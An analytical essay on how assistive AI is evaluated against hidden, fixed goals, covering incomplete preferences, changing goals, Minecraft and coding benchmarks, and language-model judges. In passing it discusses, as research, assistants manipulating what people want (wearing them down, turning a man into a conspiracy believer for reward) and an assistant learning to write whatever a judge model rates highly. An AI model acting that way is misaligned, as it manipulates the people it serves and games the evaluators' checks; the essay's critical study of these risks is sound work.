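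An assistant limited to the 661 household goals gives zero probability to the goal of packing glasses for a move. Bayes' rule only multiplies probabilities, so watching the person for longer can't raise it above zero. The undecided shopper has no settled goal for the evaluator to give the oracle assistant, so there is no oracle result with which to normalise the score.

An incomplete goal is sometimes easy to handle. If the builder doesn't mind which wood the porch is made of, the evaluator can accept any type in those cells. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case, called a preferential gap, in which a person prefers neither of two options but doesn't find them equally good either. Suppose someone can't choose between a wooden cabin and a stone tower. If they found the two equally good, adding a window they like to the cabin should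 make them prefer the cabin. If they still can't choose, their view can't be represented by giving each house a single score. The cabin and the tower would need the same score, so the improved cabin would score higher than the tower, even though the person doesn't prefer it.

The Minecraft score leaves out the parent's wish because the reward ignores who placed each block. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a reward added up step by step cannot easily represent a wish about how events unfold, such as keeping a promise, unless the state records all the relevant history.

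### From an assigned goal to one's own

To apply a simulated result to ordinary users, a researcher has to infer that it holds for participants with assigned goals, and then that it also holds for users with goals of their own. The household and Minecraft studies, with 10 to 16 participants each, provide some evidence for the first inference but none for the second, because the experimenters assigned every goal.

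A participant in the Minecraft study would have failed at the task by deciding halfway through that the house needed a bigger window, or by keeping one of the assistant's mistakes because it looked nice. Running the study with 1,600 people instead of 16 would make the estimates more precise, but it would not show what the assistant does for someone without a blueprint.

The original *CraftAssist* builders chose their own houses, but a finished house shows only the final design. Someone may have started on a hut and added a second floor an hour later. The benchmark gives another person the two-storey house as a plan to follow from the first block, so it leaves out any changes of mind the original builder had.

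People may also behave differently when the goal is theirs. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch et al., 2026) cites an experiment, *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche et al., 2026), that compared goals people set themselves with goals an AI wrote for them. People were more likely to act on their own goals, even when the AI's were equally relevant and better formulated. The experiment concerned motivation, so it doesn't show how an assistant's help would change. Someone who cares about the house might correct mistakes sooner, which would give the assistant more evidence, or might take over the interesting parts and leave the assistant less to do.

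An experiment could test whether the assistant's contribution changes when people choose their own goals. Participants in one group would each design a house before the test and then build it with the assistant. Each design would also be assigned to someone in a second group. Both groups would build the same houses, and the evaluator could still count correct blocks, so a difference in the assistant's contribution would come from whose goal it was. Participants in the shopping study had picked their own products, but no group received someone else's choice. The experiment would still leave out people who have not yet decided what they want.

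### Goals that form or change during the task

Psychologists have long doubted that people have a complete set of preferences before they are asked. In experiments in the 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a choice between a bet with a likely small win and one with an unlikely large win. Many chose the likely win but put a higher price on the other bet when asked what each was worth. Their answers depended partly on how they were asked, which suggests that people work out at least some of their preferences when they need them.

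Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on this research and suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as safety and beauty, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then decides. The weighing depends on the situation and may leave some options unranked. On this account, an assistant that sees only the final choice doesn't know the reasons behind it, so it can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the next choice.

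Molinaro and colleagues apply similar ideas to office work. People often discover what they want by starting the work, and their immediate tasks serve larger aims that they may never mention. Bond, Carlson and Keeney found in *Generating Objectives* (2008) that people asked to list their objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important. An evaluator who asked for a complete goal at the start would therefore be scoring the assistant against an incomplete list.

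Some tests have begun to let goals change. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) turns existing single-question tasks into conversations in which the user reveals the request bit by bit, revises it, or switches to something else, while keeping each task's original scoring. Across several model families, models that do well when they get the full request at once do substantially worse in these conversations.

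In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) study a robot that helps someone cook, with up to 30 possible recipes. The robot tracks several possible explanations of the person's actions and checks whether each is still plausible. When it detects that the person has changed recipes, it reconsiders which past actions are relevant to the new one. It also chooses help that encourages the person to act in a way that shows which of the remaining recipes they are making. Ghose and colleagues report that the robot finds the new goal quickly and shortens the task compared with three other goal-prediction methods.

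A method built for fixed goals adapts slowly when a person changes their mind. Suppose a person steps towards their current goal with probability 0.9 and the other way with probability 0.1. They take ten steps towards A, then decide to go to B. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal needs ten steps towards B to return to a 50% belief in A, because the old evidence still counts in full. If the assistant allows a 5% chance of a change of mind before each step, its belief in A is about 99% after the first ten steps, 65% after one step towards B, and 16% after two. However, it would also interpret two careless steps in a row as a change of goal.

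These tests don't assume the goal stays fixed, but they still need a known goal at every point. Ghose and colleagues can report that the robot found the right recipe only because they know which recipe the person switched to. In Tack and colleagues' conversations, the original task still determines which answers are correct. Neither score is designed for a change of mind that the assistant caused.

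### When the assistant changes what the person wants

In the assistance game, the assistant can't change the goal θ, because the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aH, aR) cover only the state of the world. The assistant therefore can't persuade a simulated person with a blueprint to want a different house, and a manipulative assistant would gain nothing by trying.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the model so that the goal can move as well:

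T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Here a is the AI's action, and θ covers anything that affects how the person judges it, including beliefs and moods. This extension doesn't settle which θ to use for the score. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could come to have. Adding θ to the state description doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because someone still has to choose between the person's different judgements.

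Suppose a builder wants a flat roof, but the assistant starts adding a pitched roof of 20 blocks on top. After ten blocks, the builder comes to like it and wants all 20. If the assistant had done nothing, the builder would have kept the flat roof and been content. The Minecraft score, which gives +1 for a correct block and −1 for a wrong one, therefore depends on whether the evaluator uses the builder's original goal or the new one.

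| Goal used for the score | Assistant builds the pitched roof | Assistant stands still |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's goal at the start | −20 | 0 |
| The builder's goal when each block is placed | 0 | 0 |
| The builder's goal at the end | +20 | 0 |

The same 20 blocks count as a disaster, a waste of time or excellent help, depending on the row. In the last row, the two columns are judged against different houses, because each assistant leaves the builder wanting a different one. A hidden-goal benchmark has no rule for choosing between the rows, so an assistant that shapes the goal has no defined score.

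Scoring by the final goal could reward an assistant for wearing people down, even though people often know their goals best afterwards. If an evaluator took whatever house the builder ended up with as the goal, every block the builder merely tolerated would count as correct.

Adding up the person's judgements at each moment has a similar problem. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 the first time, but it turns him into a believer who rates further exposure at +100. From the third step on, the system gains by having converted him.

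An assistant can also harm a person by keeping to their original goal. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant pushes him into that life, which makes him miserable, and keeps encouraging him because it is what he once wanted.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the standard and find that each one either permits influence that people may not want or makes the assistant too cautious. One of the more cautious rules requires an assistant to do at least as well as an inactive one according to every θ the person could come to have. In the roof example, this rule would forbid the pitched roof but allow the assistant to build the walls, which both versions of the house need. If the person's possible wishes had nothing in common, the assistant might have to do nothing.

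Influence is easier to measure than to judge. Carroll and colleagues define it as the difference between how a person's goals develop with the assistant and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. An evaluator could approximate this by asking people to describe the house they have in mind, then randomly assigning half to build with an assistant and half to build alone. If pitched roofs were much more common in the first group, the assistant would have influenced what people built. The evaluator still wouldn't know whether it had taught them something about roofs or just made flat ones too much trouble. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about alignment in general, arguing that if we look only at whether people's preferences are satisfied, we can't tell whether a system respected their choices or shaped them.

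### Training without a goal, testing with one

One response to these difficulties is to train an assistant that doesn't need to know the goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives as one reason for using empowerment that people may not know their goals or may change them. Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to the coding assistant described earlier, which learns to write only the predictable part of a program. In training, the language model that judges what is predictable receives the code so far but not the problem the code is meant to solve.

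Their main evaluation, however, is a hidden-goal benchmark that uses 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. A large language model plays the programmer and reads the problem, while the assistant sees only the unfinished code and suggests a continuation. The simulated programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion and adds up to ten tokens (short pieces of text). This repeats for at most 50 rounds, and then a program runs the problem's test cases on the resulting code.

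Ellis and colleagues report how often the code passes every test, how often the programmer accepts a suggestion, and a third measure that combines success with effort:

discounted pass rate = (1 if the code passes, otherwise 0) × 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

A correct program scores about 0.89 if the programmer reads 200 tokens of suggestions and writes 200, and about 0.82 if the programmer writes all 400 alone. A program that fails even one test scores 0, however little work it took. Two of the three measures therefore require a known task.

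Measuring the acceptance rate doesn't require a specified goal, so an evaluator could collect it from people working on their own projects. The published results show why that would be risky. In one set of tests, with Llama-3.3-70B acting as the programmer, Ellis and colleagues compared their method with untrained assistants limited to ten tokens per suggestion.

| Assistant model | Suggestions accepted, trained | Suggestions accepted, untrained | Problems solved, trained | Problems solved, untrained |
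|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 53.7% | 28.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 59.2% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.9% | 59.7% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The simulated programmer accepted the untrained assistant's suggestions more often in all three comparisons but solved fewer problems with it. For Qwen3-8B, the difference in problems solved could be chance. Someone who had only the acceptance rates would have picked the worse assistant each time. The tables don't include the programmer working alone, so they don't show how much either assistant helped.

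The study with 18 people also used assigned goals. Each participant got one of two problems, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid with lava squares. They worked on it for up to 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, so they knew the task well before they got help. Participants could run test cases, but Ellis and colleagues report no pass rate. They report that people accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant.

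Those results also come from a less cautious version of the assistant than the one in the simulated tests. In those tests, with Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, the method learned from continuations with a total probability above about 80%. Based on a pilot, Ellis and colleagues lowered this threshold to about 6% for the study with people, to allow much longer suggestions. The study suggests that people like this version, while the simulated tests suggest that a more cautious one helps a model solve problems. Neither the study nor the tests involved a programmer who was still deciding what to build.

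### Written tasks and a language model as judge

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a way to use hidden goals in tasks other than building with blocks. Researchers would collect many written descriptions of tasks that people might want done. One language model would play a person with one of these tasks, and it and the assistant would act by sending chat messages. Another language model would decide at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could instead be a set of test cases, some of them hidden even from the person. Ellis and colleagues' evaluation comes close to the programming version, although they didn't use the tests for training.

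The proposal would cover many more kinds of help than the present benchmarks do. It would also give the assistant a reason to ask questions, because the person couldn't fit everything about a complicated task into the first message. But somebody would still write the task before the conversation began, and the judge would use the same description at the end.

Unlike a blueprint, the descriptions would also be incomplete. If the task is to plan a birthday party for a six-year-old, one judge might consider the plan finished once it has a date, a cake and some games, while another might insist on a budget. Both judgments would fit the description, so the judge's own standards become part of the hidden goal. To find out how much this matters, an evaluator could ask several people to judge the same conversations from the same descriptions. If they often disagreed, a single model's verdict would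 depend on standards that nobody had specified.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect less deception under this scheme than when people rate the responses, because an assistant that fooled the simulated person would still have to satisfy an equally capable judge that had been given the real task. The argument is reasonable, but the judge also reads text, so an assistant might learn to write whatever the judge rates highly. Hidden test cases don't have this weakness. Using different models for the person and the judge would also help, since one model in both roles could make the same mistake twice, much like the shared planner in the household tests.

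Changes of mind would cause more trouble. If the simulated person decided during the chat to hold the party outdoors, a judge using the original description might penalise the assistant for going along with it. The researchers could tell the judge to respect such changes, but the assistant would then score better by talking the person into a party that was easier to plan, which is the kind of influence Carroll and colleagues warn about.

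### What a known, fixed goal is good for

A benchmark can expose a bad method without resembling all of life. The first assistant trained with PPO built none of the house, even though the goal was complete, stayed the same and was known to the person. There is little reason to expect it to do better with a builder who is still deciding what to build. Failure under these easy conditions is evidence against a method that is supposed to work by inferring what people want.

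This argument doesn't apply equally to every kind of assistant. An assistant that began by showing the person three sketches of possible houses would waste time and score badly if the person already had a blueprint. It might still be the best choice for someone with no plan. The low score would be a reason not to use it for copying houses, but not a reason to avoid using it to help people choose a design.

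Known goals also make comparisons repeatable, since another team could later test a new assistant on the same Minecraft houses. If every user built a different house and changed it along the way, some of the difference between two assistants' results would come from the houses and the users, and researchers would need many more people to detect the effect of the assistants themselves. This would be the biggest problem for ablations, where the effects are often only a few percentage points.

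The results are most likely to carry over to tasks where people actually settle the goal beforehand. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject preferences as a general target for AI systems, accept that learning a reward can work in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh everything they care about on one scale. Making a failing test pass or putting the shopping away may well be such a task. Evaluators would still have to test the assistant with people pursuing their own goals, but they would have less reason to expect different results.

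For open-ended work, an assistant could score higher while helping less. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that discovering a more important goal can be a good outcome even if people complete fewer of the goals they started with. Suppose an assistant asks why someone wants a bigger house, and the person realises that they only need a shed. The assistant would fail if it were scored against the blueprint. The evaluator would have to ask the person whether the assistant had helped, perhaps some weeks later, and so would rely on the kind of rating that a known goal was meant to replace.
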